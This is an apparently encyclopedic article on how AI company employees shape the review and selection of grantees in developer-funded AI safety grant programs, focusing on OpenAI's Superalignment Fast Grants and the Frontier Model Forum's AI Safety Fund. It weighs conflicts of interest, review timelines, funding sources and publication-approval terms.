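# Company employees as reviewers and selectors in developer-funded AI safety grant programs

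## How a grant program chooses, and where company employees come in

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, employ safety researchers. Several also fund outside researchers, mostly in universities, non-profit organisations and small firms, to study how such models can fail or do harm. A developer-funded program is a grant program for outside researchers that gets all or part of its money from a developer of frontier models. The donor is the company or other body whose money the program gives away; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all been donors. Grants range from some tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to $2 million in cash, and most applicants get nothing. In some programs, employees of a donor act as in-house reviewers, who score proposals, advise on them or decide which ones to fund. These reviewers may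 be judging research that could find faults in their own employer's products.

AI companies have several reasons to fund outside safety research. In 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. It explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It also argued that if today's dominant methods stop working on stronger models, the field will want ideas that were developed independently of them. A company may also hope to draw new people into the field. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, for example, were open to researchers who had never worked on alignment. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that AI agents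 from many organisations will soon be trading and negotiating with one another, and that no single lab can make that safe.

Critics suspect that companies also use grants to improve their reputations. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* urges OpenAI to give researchers access to its data. It recalls that in 2019 Meta announced grants of $50,000 to six scientists studying Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling that the article quotes, Meta's leaders were at the same time pressing the company's internal researchers to amend their work to limit its liability. This is evidence about how Meta treated its own staff, but it doesn't show how Meta picked the six scientists. Still, a company might announce the same program whether it wanted to learn about its faults or improve its reputation. The difference would show, if anywhere, in which proposals it funded.

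### The stages of selection

Most research funders work in roughly the same way. *Review of peer review* (2023), a study by the consultancy Technopolis for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, describes the baseline process: the applicant submits a proposal, the funder's office checks that it is eligible, two or three outside experts review it, a panel ranks it against the others, and the organisation's leadership signs off the result. Developer-funded programs depart from this baseline. The baseline also leaves out some of the points where a donor's employee can have most effect, because they come before the first application arrives or after the last decision.

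Company employees can first influence a grant program when its topics are chosen. When Thinking Machines Lab opened a program in August 2026, it listed promising research directions in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. The company releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and its list focused on problems with such models, such as whether safeguards survive further training. It called the list deliberately incomplete, but the grants were credits of up to $50,000 for its own platform, Tinker, which would be of little use to a researcher who wanted to interview users or prove a theorem. Google DeepMind and four other funders jointly issued a call with an agenda drawn from three papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names the papers, which came from Google DeepMind, the foundation itself, and the Advanced Research and Invention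 Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Funders naturally build on their own thinking, but an employee who helps draft the topic list shapes the whole pool of applicants. This influence is hard to detect because there is no record of the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

Next somebody has to write the call for proposals, which sets out what research the program wants, who may apply and what criteria reviewers will use. The multi-agent call lists fit with the research agenda first among its considerations, ahead of scientific quality. By contrast, OpenAI's 2026 call for research on teenagers' development included the criterion of whether a project could produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favoured the providers of AI products. The same call allowed a preference for research involving ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot. Both provisions are defensible, and a study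 of ChatGPT might well be the most useful one to do. But whoever drafts such criteria decides what later reviewers may reward, even if all the reviewers are outsiders.

A program can also invite researchers to apply instead of holding an open competition. The AI Safety Fund, to which four developers contributed, gave its first grants to researchers it had solicited (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). In a program like this, an employee who suggests whom to invite may have more influence over who gets funded than anyone who later scores the proposals. Open programs also limit who can apply, though less tightly, through their eligibility rules. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) exclude the company's employees, directors and contractors, along with members of their immediate families and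 households.

First screening is clerical in the baseline process, but many programs ask for a short expression of interest first and invite only the better applicants to submit a full proposal, so their screeners are already judging merit. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that in one of its own safety grant programs, over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and the institute selected the final 20. More than two-thirds of the applicants were therefore rejected before the panel began. If a donor's employees had made that first cut, an independent panel could not have helped the applicants they rejected.

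When two or three reviewers score each proposal and their marks are simply averaged, one in-house reviewer supplies a third or a half of the result. UKRI reports broad agreement that adding reviewers makes decisions more reliable, with several studies putting the useful limit at about five. Some company programs do not mix insiders and outsiders. For a program on AI and mental health, OpenAI (2025) told applicants that "a panel of internal researchers and experts" would review their proposals. The program offered up to $2 million in total, and OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 entries. In its guide for applicants, *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab allowed itself one week from the deadline to review everything, which would leave little time to recruit two or three outside experts per proposal.

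People who score proposals may have no power to decide which ones are funded. At ARIA, technical reviewers mark each proposal against the criteria, but no reviewer can advance or reject a candidate. The programme director weighs the scores and comments and makes the final recommendations. The phrase "company staff reviewed the proposals" could therefore describe a company employee in the technical reviewer's role, who would advise, or one in the director's role, who would come close to choosing the grantees alone.

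The panel then discusses the proposals. Public funders commonly send a staff member to explain the scheme's aims and keep the discussion on the criteria, and UKRI found that these representatives generally have no vote. A company's representative could still influence the decision without one. For example, if a panel likes a proposal, the representative might say that an internal team tried the idea last year and it failed. If that work is unpublished, nobody else in the room can check the remark, which may be both true and decisive. UKRI also notes that when panel members discuss their scores, the scores within that panel converge without becoming more reliable overall, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence of a sound choice than it appears.

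The final decision may be a formality, with a senior manager approving a ranked list, or it may be the entire selection process. Under what UKRI calls programme manager's discretion, applications go straight to one member of the funder's staff, who can recommend awards or make them alone. Public funders have used this method, with some success, for emergencies and for risky ideas that cautious panels would turn down. The objection is that the decision depends heavily on one person's opinion and others cannot see how it was made. Managers do not always use all the freedom they have. In one case they awarded much less this way than the 5 per cent of the budget that the rules allowed. Some panels use a wildcard, which lets each member guarantee money for one proposal whatever its ranking, provided the member has no conflict of interest. A veto is the power to stop a proposal that everyone else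 supports. Thinking Machines Lab explicitly has this power, since it selects participants in its "sole discretion" and may reject any application for any reason. When several donors share a call, each may hold a partial veto, because a project that one donor declines will be funded only if another is willing to pay.

The last stage is the contract, through which the company can affect what the public learns from a project after it has been selected. Thinking Machines Lab claims no ownership of a grantee's research and encourages publication. But before publishing any work that uses the company's materials or mentions the company, the grantee must send it a copy and wait for written approval. Those materials include components of the company's services, and the grant consists of credits for one of those services, so the condition probably applies to most of the funded work. A university could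 sign a separate agreement that would override it. OpenAI's Fast Grants had lighter terms, asking for a short progress email every quarter and expecting grantees to make their results public. Contract terms can also affect which projects are proposed, because a researcher who knows them in advance may choose a safer project or not apply.

### Two kinds of conflict

An applicant conflict is a tie between a reviewer and an applicant, such as a shared employer, recent co-authorship or financial ties. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company might receive a proposal from her former doctoral supervisor, with whom she published a paper last spring. She may want him to succeed, or may trust his judgement more than a stranger would. Usually, she would recuse herself from discussing and scoring that proposal, a colleague would take it over, and she would continue reviewing the rest. Thinking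 Machines Lab's exclusion of employees' families addresses this kind of conflict.

A reviewer has a donor conflict when she has a stake in the donor's interests, such as a salary or shares, and a proposal could help or hurt the donor. For example, the same researcher might own shares in her employer and review a proposal, from applicants she has no ties to, to test whether the company's chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier. A bad result could bring lawsuits and lower the value of her shares. A donor conflict can also lead a reviewer to favour a proposal, if the study looks likely to vindicate a product or do useful engineering for the company cheaply.

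Applicant conflicts occur wherever specialists judge one another's work, but a donor conflict can arise only where the donor has a stake in the findings. A public agency that funds chatbot research does not ordinarily sell chatbots. If one of its reviewers owns shares in an AI company, the agency can find another who does not. In a company program, every colleague who could replace a reviewer is paid by the same employer, and many are likely to hold its shares, so recusal only passes the proposal to someone with much the same interest. The same problem would arise if a drug company's staff chose which outside trials of its drugs to fund.

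### Three arrangements

A developer can fund outside research through an in-house program, with its own staff handling everything, including the call for proposals, the review and the payments. It can leave that work to an administrator, an outside organisation that acts on the donors' behalf, as the developers behind the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* did at first. Or it can pay into a coalition fund alongside governments, foundations or other donors. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, is one such fund.

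| Arrangement | Example | Size | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt | OpenAI |
| Outside administrator | AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | The Meridian Institute at first; since its closure, announced in June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are donors |
| Coalition fund | The Alignment Project | Over £27 million | UK AISI |

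The categories overlap, since the AI Safety Fund also took money from foundations. Company staff can also be involved when an outside organization administers a fund. When the AI Safety Fund began, it was to have an advisory committee that included independent experts and experts from AI companies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. An advisory committee advises on a fund's priorities or awards but does not necessarily make the final decision.

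### The case for and against in-house reviewers

The argument for using company staff is that they know things other reviewers do not. They work with the models every day, including unreleased ones, and know which ideas colleagues have already tried without publishing the results. They can spot a proposal that would repeat old work or use a method bound to fail on a current system.

However, company employees may favour research that suits the company or resembles their own. This can happen without bad faith, because someone who has spent years on a method will easily see its promise and may be slower to see a rival's. OpenAI's reasons for funding outsiders give this objection some weight. It wants independent teams to explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", and the people who drew up the roadmap are awkwardly placed to choose those ideas. For its 2026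 gift, OpenAI left the choice to the Alignment Project and said its money would fund more of the proposals already vetted there without influencing the selection process.

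## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and other programs run in-house

OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants on 14 December 2023 and chose the grantees itself. The program took its name from the company's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that such systems could arrive within ten years and that existing safety methods might not work on them. Those methods relied on people to judge a model's output, and people cannot reliably judge, for example, a million lines of complicated code they do not understand.

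OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants program offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The University of Technology Sydney told its staff that the larger project grants would run for one to two years. The $10 million total would pay for five grants at the maximum, 100 at the minimum, or 66 fellowships.

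The topics OpenAI said it particularly wanted to fund included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems), and weak-to-strong generalization (how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it). OpenAI's own team was already studying weak-to-strong generalization. Applicants could also propose other topics.

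### How OpenAI judged the applications

According to the program's fine print, OpenAI would pick prospective winners after "our review of applications" and tell them that they had preliminary approval. It would then confirm some details, carry out due diligence and give final approval "on our end". It aimed to pay within a month of the preliminary decision. So OpenAI controlled every step. The wording does not rule out outside readers who advised the company, but OpenAI did not mention any.

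It is less clear which employees reviewed the applications. The announcement credits 18 contributors, including Sutskever and Leike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, is listed first and seems to have played a major role in creating the program. He wrote on the day of the launch that he was "excited to have made this happen". But the 18 contributors were not necessarily the reviewers, since a company may credit someone for editing an announcement or building its web page. The best guess is that members of the Superalignment team read the applications, because they knew the subject.

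OpenAI published no scoring sheet. The closest thing to one was the program's FAQ, which told applicants they would stand out if they could crisply describe their background, their concrete plans and why the work mattered for aligning AGI, meaning an AI system about as capable as a person across the board. It also asked them to keep the main application short and link to anything longer. This advice is sensible but leaves reviewers a lot of freedom. One reviewer could judge a project by its importance to the field and another by its fit with OpenAI's own view of the problem, and both would be following the guidance.

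Some applicants may have dropped out before anyone at OpenAI saw their ideas. OpenAI capped universities' overhead, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration, at 10 per cent of a project's direct costs. A university could therefore add at most $50,000 to a project with $500,000 in direct costs, and many universities charge more. OpenAI told applicants to agree the overhead rate with their institution in advance. At UTS, the central grants office submitted all applications and set its own deadline of 9 February 2024, nine days before OpenAI's. The cap left more money for research, but it favoured applicants whose institutions were willing to accept less overhead.

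OpenAI required little of the winners beyond the quarterly emails and a final write-up, usually their published papers. It would pay some longer grants annually, after a "lightweight review of progress". Universities would generally receive the money as a gift, which usually gives a funder less control than a research contract does. OpenAI also invited winners to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and planned office hours where they could discuss their work. This access would have been valuable to the newcomers the program was trying to attract. It also gave grantees a reason to stay on good terms with the company's staff, especially if they were waiting for a second payment.

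OpenAI does not appear to have published its reviewers' names or scores, a conflict-of-interest rule for them, or any account of the proposals they rejected. The program's own pages also do not give the number of applications or awards. Some of this is ordinary discretion, because rejected applicants may not want others to know they applied. But OpenAI could publish a conflict-of-interest rule and the number of applications without embarrassing anyone.

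Another funder published more in the same period. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research among other things, paid out about $5.4 million in the 11 months to March 2024. Its payout report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, gives the number of applications (825) and the number accepted (159), while letting 25 grantees remain publicly anonymous. The report names nine authors, including the fund's chair, so an unhappy applicant would know whom to ask, although those nine may not have judged every application.

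### How much of the money was Schmidt's

OpenAI described the program as a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how much each was paying. According to Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's report, "a portion" of the money came from Schmidt. One online commenter at the time put the share from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, at half or more.

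The tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit arm fit that remark fairly well. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) lists $5,023,159 in contributions for 2023, the year the program launched, up from $1,611 the year before. The 2023 total was about half the program's announced budget. Fortune (2026) reported that contributions fell back to $4,433 in 2024.

This does not prove that the money was Schmidt's. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the source, and Schmidt could have paid grantees directly. If he gave much more than half, the excess must have been paid another way or after 2024. About half is therefore a reasonable guess, and "at least half" is possible but less well supported.

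If Schmidt paid half, OpenAI's employees were giving away a large amount of his money, and he could have asked for a say in who received it. Whether he did is unknown. His philanthropy Schmidt Sciences later ran its own $10 million program for AI safety research, in which OpenAI's role was to give researchers access to its models.

### What four weeks allow

OpenAI gave applicants more than nine weeks to write their proposals and promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, so answers were due by 17 March, 20 working days later.

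By a rough calculation, this pace may have left only minutes for reading each application. Suppose that 1,000 people applied, which is plausible because OpenAI's later program on AI and mental health drew more applicants with a fifth of the money. Suppose also that ten employees each read applications for two hours a day, since they all had other work, and kept the last week for discussing the best proposals and writing to applicants. They would have had 15 days for reading, or 300 hours in total. If two people read every application, each reading could last an average of nine minutes. With 2,500 applications, the average would fall below four minutes.

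A sensible team would divide its time unevenly. It could have one person look at each application for five minutes, which would take about 83 hours, and spend the remaining 217 hours on the best 100. Each of those would get about 130 minutes, enough for three people to read it for more than 40 minutes each, which is a respectable review of a short proposal. But the team would reject the other 900 applications based on one person's five-minute impression.

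These inputs are all guesses, and twice as many readers would have had twice as long for each application. But the general point holds even if the guesses are off by a fair amount. In five minutes, a specialist can see whether a plan is concrete and uses a method she knows, but she can hardly work through an unfamiliar argument from someone she has never heard of. A hurried first cut is therefore hardest on unconventional newcomers, even though the program had set out to find new people.

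A company can also review applications faster with its own employees, because it would have to find outside reviewers, brief them and check them for ties to the applicants.

Grant programs still have good reason to move quickly. If superintelligence might be ten years away, as OpenAI believed, a year of paperwork uses up a tenth of the time available. Slow programs also waste applicants' time. If 1,000 people apply and 50 win, each extra hour of form-filling takes a combined 950 hours from people who get no money. And a student who hears in March can still plan the next academic year, but by November may have taken another job.

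The case is much stronger for small awards than for large ones. A mistaken $150,000 fellowship would have cost OpenAI 1.5 per cent of its fund, and the student might still have learned something useful, whereas a mistaken $2 million grant would have cost a fifth of the fund. OpenAI promised to answer both kinds of applicant within four weeks. It could have kept that deadline for students and sent the largest proposals to outside experts for another month, with little harm to anyone.

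### What became of the grants

If OpenAI kept to its timetable, it had paid out most of the money by mid-April 2024. By then the team behind the program was losing members. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Aschenbrenner. He later disputed the leaking allegation and, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, said the company had cited his warnings to the board about its security as a reason for firing him. Neither article connects his dismissal with the grants.

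Sutskever and Leike left in May, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it. So for at least part of the time that OpenAI was advertising $10 million for outsiders, its own safety researchers apparently had less computing power than they had expected.

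The grantees had lost several of the people most likely to understand their work. A researcher with a two-year grant might have needed someone at OpenAI to review her progress in the spring of 2025, a year after the team ended. It is unclear who did such reviews, or who read the quarterly emails in the meantime. A public agency usually has a permanent office that keeps the files when a program manager leaves, but a program that depends on one research team can lose its expertise and its knowledge of past grants in a few weeks.

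OpenAI paid at least some of the grants. Kindora, a website that compiles nonprofits' grant records, lists superalignment research awards of $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, and another large award to Harvard. It dates them to 2025, but that is probably the year OpenAI filed its return. Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, a similar profile, dates Carnegie Mellon's grant to 2024. Together, the two $950,000 awards would have used 19 per cent of the announced fund.

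The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, in about 20 grants by Impala's count. An automated news summary, AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, lists research grants to more than a dozen universities and $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, a separate program. So the nonprofit cannot have paid out the full $10 million for superalignment research that year. It may have held back second-year instalments, the fellowships and Schmidt's share may have gone through other accounts, or OpenAI may have awarded less than it announced.

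Altman signed the 2024 return, OpenAI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025), on 17 November 2025, 20 months after applicants were due to hear back. Outsiders can name several of the winners mainly because American law requires nonprofits to list the organisations they fund. If OpenAI had paid for everything through its for-profit company, it would not have had to list them.

### Other programs run by a single company

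OpenAI had already used a similar arrangement for its Cybersecurity Grant Program. Under the *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), the company evaluates proposals and may accept or reject any at its sole discretion. It promises that only "authorized individuals at the company" can see them. This is meant to protect applicants, but it also seems to rule out outside reviewers. Applicants must disclose earlier research and outside funding connected with their project, but the terms include no similar requirement for reviewers and no rule about reviewers' conflicts of interest.

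The same terms let OpenAI end a grantee's participation if it decides that the work creates a risk of liability or harm for the company or anyone else. Any funder of security research would want a similar clause, because a project could produce a working tool for criminals. But the wording is broad enough that OpenAI could also remove a grantee whose study found a serious security flaw in its own products, if it decided that the finding exposed it to liability.

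When Thinking Machines Lab announced its safety grants in August 2026, it told applicants more about its criteria than OpenAI had with its advice to be concrete, clear and concise. It said it would consider how directly a proposal addressed important safety problems, how likely the project was to succeed, and whether a proposed test measured what it was supposed to measure. It also wanted methods that other people could easily implement, reproduce and apply in new settings. It did not say how it would weight the criteria or who would apply them.

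Under the program's terms, Thinking Machines Lab receives a permanent licence to use grantees' work for any legal purpose, including to train and improve its own products. A reviewer on its staff might prefer a simple, general, easy-to-use method for scientific reasons, but the same choice would also benefit her employer, and no one could tell from the list of winners which motive had guided her.

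Thinking Machines Lab did invite some research that could be awkward for it. It suggested that applicants estimate the greatest harm an open-weight model could do after release, and how quickly a determined attacker could remove its safeguards. It also welcomed results showing that some protections cannot work. Inviting this research counts in the company's favour, since it sells itself partly on open models. But its right to approve papers before publication still applies to much of this work, so it would need to let critical findings be published as well as select critical projects.

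The application consisted of a one-page summary, the researchers' CVs and some contact details, so the single week set aside for review may well be enough. But with such a short proposal, the CV makes up more of the evidence, and a well-known name is likely to count for more. The grants are small, which makes this risk easier to accept.

The same company took applications continuously for a broader program of research grants, which started at $5,000, and aimed to answer within a week. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lists several early recipients, including a chemistry laboratory at Stanford. Without a common deadline, reviewers cannot rank a proposal against all of its rivals. They have to judge it against a standard of what is good enough, which can drift unnoticed from month to month.

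The donor's conflict of interest was clearest in OpenAI's 2025 program on AI and mental health, where an internal panel reviewed the applications. Associated Press' *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* notes that the company's for-profit arm issued the call. At the time, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions in people with no history of mental illness. Its employees were therefore choosing among studies whose findings might be used against it in court. They may have chosen well, and the company may have wanted to know the truth, but outsiders had no way to check. Adding some independent psychiatrists to the panel would have cost very little.

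OpenAI has been more willing to name winners in other fields. In August 2026 it announced 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI that would share $1 million. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the recipients came from across the American political spectrum and included the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute. Readers can check such a list for an obvious political slant, but they would also need to know who had applied to tell whether the company had avoided its critics.

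Anthropic's main program for outsiders is closer to an apprenticeship. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a fellowship that provides funding and company mentors and has fellows work on some of Anthropic's highest-priority safety questions. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 per cent of them have published work from their fellowship. Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, recommends the program to applicants.

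It is reasonable for such a program to favour the company's own agenda, because that is its stated purpose and a mentor can give better help on a subject she knows. But OpenAI said that the field needed ideas developed independently of the large companies, and this kind of program serves a different purpose. A researcher who wanted to show that Anthropic's whole approach was mistaken might do excellent work, but Anthropic would first have to accept her as a fellow.

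## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and its outside administrator

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. On 25 October that year, seven weeks before OpenAI launched its Fast Grants, the four companies and several philanthropic donors promised more than $10 million to a new AI Safety Fund. They chose the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy in the United States, to run it. The donors were Eric Schmidt, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

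An outside administrator removes the most obvious donor conflict. A Meridian employee reading a proposal to attack Google's chatbot did not work for Google, and Meridian sold no AI models whose flaws a study could expose. But Meridian announced its closure in May 2025, after researchers had submitted proposals for the fund's second round and before the winners were announced. The Forum then took over the fund. This history suggests that companies that give up control over choosing grantees can easily get it back.

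### What the donors settled first

The donors chose the fund's subject before Meridian began work. According to the joint announcement, also published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the fund would mainly support new ways to evaluate and red-team models (probe them systematically for harmful capabilities and outputs). Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and they described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. The subject was worthwhile, and the research could well reveal faults in the donors' models. But proposals to study how the companies made safety decisions, or to work out the mathematics of a new approach to alignment, had little chance of being funded.

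In April 2024 the fund narrowed its scope to research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models, the Frontier Model Forum reported. This excluded models that the companies were still testing. The limit could suit a donor, because a serious flaw found before release may delay a product, while one found afterwards usually gives the company something to fix. There is also an innocent explanation, since only the companies could give outsiders access to unreleased models and Meridian could not make them do so.

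An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page about the fund called it independently administered and described its mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum. Both descriptions can be true, because Meridian could choose freely among the proposals it received, while the donors had a large say in their topics.

The amount each donor paid is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists a $1 million grant for the fund to Meridian Prime, the charity through which Meridian ran it. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, an entry in a nonprofit database, lists another $1 million from a foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Forum later put the fund's total at $12 million. If the other three developers each gave as much as OpenAI, the companies supplied $4 million and the philanthropic donors $8 million. This is only a guess, because any of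 the companies could have given more by another route. Still, philanthropists quite possibly paid for most of the fund, which the companies' industry body came to control.

### Meridian and its advisory committee

Since 1997, Meridian had brought groups together to work on problems such as climate change, food systems and public health. It also acted as a fiscal sponsor, holding and managing money for other people's projects. It had no obvious stake in whether an AI model passed a safety test. But it did not mention AI when it later described its past 28 years of work, so it probably needed specialists to judge the proposals.

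The advisory committee was meant to help with this. It was to include independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience, and the companies said it would support Meridian's work. Meridian described a stronger role for the companies in its own launch notice, which the grants website Granted AI reproduces. It said it would work in partnership with the Forum to draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise.

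Meridian's notice also promised an advisory board to guide the fund's strategy and priorities. The companies had promised a board in almost the same words, but for the Forum itself. The fund may have been meant to have both a board and a committee, or someone at Meridian may have adapted the companies' text inaccurately.

Neither Meridian nor the Forum seems to have disclosed the committee members' names, how many members came from the companies, whether the committee saw individual proposals, or whether company members left the room when a proposal concerned their employer's models. Without the names, outsiders could not check for either kind of conflict. An unsuccessful applicant, for example, could not find out whether a rival's co-author had sat on the committee.

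The few public descriptions suggest that the committee advised and Meridian decided. The committee would "support" Meridian, and in April 2024 the fund said it would consider further ways of sharing its research with the committee's "guidance". But technical advice can amount to a decision. A program officer with a background in food policy would have found it hard to overrule a company expert on how current models work. The independent experts on the committee could have done so, if there were enough of them and they knew as much about the models.

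Having an administrator also made the donors less visible. In its notice to researchers, the University of California, Santa Cruz named Meridian Prime as the funder and did not mention any AI company (UCSC, 2024). The fund's calls for proposals referred to its funders without naming them, although anyone could identify them by looking up the fund. Researchers who care where their money comes from would have wanted to see the names on the call.

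### The first round

The fund invited all of its first grantees to apply and planned to name them on its website in July 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), 12 recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000. They worked on tests of whether AI could help people misuse biology, on ways to deal with other dangerous capabilities, and on detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

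A new fund has good reasons to begin by invitation. Few teams can safely write test questions about growing dangerous viruses, and Meridian could have spent months advertising for them. But the fund does not seem to have said who drew up the list of teams to invite. Meridian may have done it alone, but given its background, it more likely asked people in the field for names. The committee's company experts were among the obvious people to ask.

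One of the two projects that the Forum has described in some detail is a test of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, had built the test. Many companies would want such a test because they need to know whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a high score would be unwelcome evidence that a model is dangerous. Meridian therefore did fund work that could produce findings unwelcome to the donors, though the donors had publicly said they were looking for findings of this kind.

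The other project, by the research company Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. Nemesys finished it early in 2025, but at the end of the year the Forum still listed the data and papers as forthcoming, pending a review of whether publication would help attackers. Checking such material before release is sensible, but the Forum did not say who was doing the check, and the same power to delay publication could be used to withhold a merely embarrassing result.

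SecureBio and Nemesys both won grants again in the second round, which was an open competition. The evaluators considered applicants' track records, and these two teams had built part of theirs with first-round money they had not competed for openly. Whoever suggested them in the first round may therefore have influenced the second too, though a funder also has good reason to return to a team that did good work.

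### The second round's calls

On 18 November 2024, the AI Safety Fund published an *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and another *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity. Both offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, with proposals due on 20 January 2025. The fund expected to support eight to ten projects across the two subjects. A month later it added an *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which also covered ways to tell whether an image, video or text came from an AI. Those projects could cost up to $500,000, and proposals were due on 31 January.

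The calls explained the selection in more detail than OpenAI had for its Fast Grants. All three listed the same eight criteria:

| Criterion | What the evaluators would look for |
|---|---|
| Impact | Practical improvements in safety that people could put to use |
| Feasibility | A timeline with milestones, and a plan for likely problems |
| Relevance | A direct connection with frontier models, and knowledge of existing research |
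| Peer review | A plan for getting and using other researchers' comments |
| Technical qualifications | Degrees, publications and earlier work in the field |
| Ethics | Safe handling of sensitive data and findings, and honesty towards collaborators |
| Equity | Benefits for diversity in research, especially for underserved groups |
| Accessibility | Open licences for the results, unless openness would do harm |

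The fund did not publish weights for these criteria. Equal weights would make a proposal's contribution to equity count as much as its effect on safety, which seems unlikely to be what the fund wanted. The evaluators therefore probably used their own weights or made an overall judgement. The calls identified the evaluators only as "our grant evaluators", without specifying whether they were Meridian's staff, members of the advisory committee or outside experts.

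Some of the criteria could have helped independent researchers. The fund accepted applicants without a record in the field if their project was promising and well defined, and it suggested that they name experienced advisers. Applicants could also let the fund share strong proposals with other philanthropists, which gave those it rejected another chance at funding. But the calls recommended papers by OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, which may have drawn applicants towards the donors' methods.

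The calls also stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would "not preclude" an award. This was useful to researchers who might otherwise not have applied, but taken literally it only ruled out disqualifying critics. An evaluator could still have given a critic's proposal six points instead of eight because of those views, and in a competition with more than 100 entries, two points could easily decide the outcome. A stronger promise would have been that evaluators would ignore applicants' opinions of the funders.

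The promise also covered applicants' views but not their likely findings, which a company may have more reason to fear. A researcher might admire Anthropic and still propose a test that its model Claude was bound to fail. OpenAI's later call for research on teenagers addressed this more directly with a criterion about findings.

### The missing conflict-of-interest policy

All three calls required applicants to be eligible under the fund's Conflict of Interest Policy. The biosecurity and cybersecurity calls linked to the policy and a grant agreement template on the fund's website. Neither document seems to be publicly available anymore, so it is unclear what the policy required.

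The calls listed the policy among the eligibility rules, so it must have applied to applicants in some way, perhaps by barring committee members from applying for grants. It would be more important to know what the policy required of the company experts on the committee. A good policy would have kept an OpenAI employee away from proposals by her friends and proposals to test OpenAI's models. The second rule is much harder to apply in this fund, because most proposals would test models from at least one of the four companies, and often from all of them.

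The fund also had, or was preparing, rules for its technical reviewers. From the second page on, the footers of the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls carry the date May 2024 and part of the title of another document, a draft of the fund's terms of reference for technical review. Someone had evidently reused the file without changing the footer. The December call on AI agents has the correct title.

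Meridian does not seem to have published the terms. The footer suggests that Meridian planned a separate technical review with written rules, instead of leaving everything to its own staff, and that these rules were still in draft a month after the fund had announced its first round. Meridian may have used other rules for the first grantees, or a less formal process because it had invited them.

Meridian deserves credit for writing a conflict policy and showing it to applicants, which OpenAI does not appear to have done for its Fast Grants. But Meridian kept the policy on a website that depended on the fund's administrator, which was about to close. If Meridian had printed the main rules in the grant calls, which universities copied and kept, people could still read them.

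### Meridian's closure

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was winding down, although the Forum gives the date as June. It blamed a financial crisis, which it attributed to a shrinking pipeline of work and a hard funding environment for American nonprofits. It laid off most of its staff, put its general counsel in charge, and planned to finish winding down by the end of September. Nothing in its statement suggests that its AI work caused the crisis or that the companies pushed it out.

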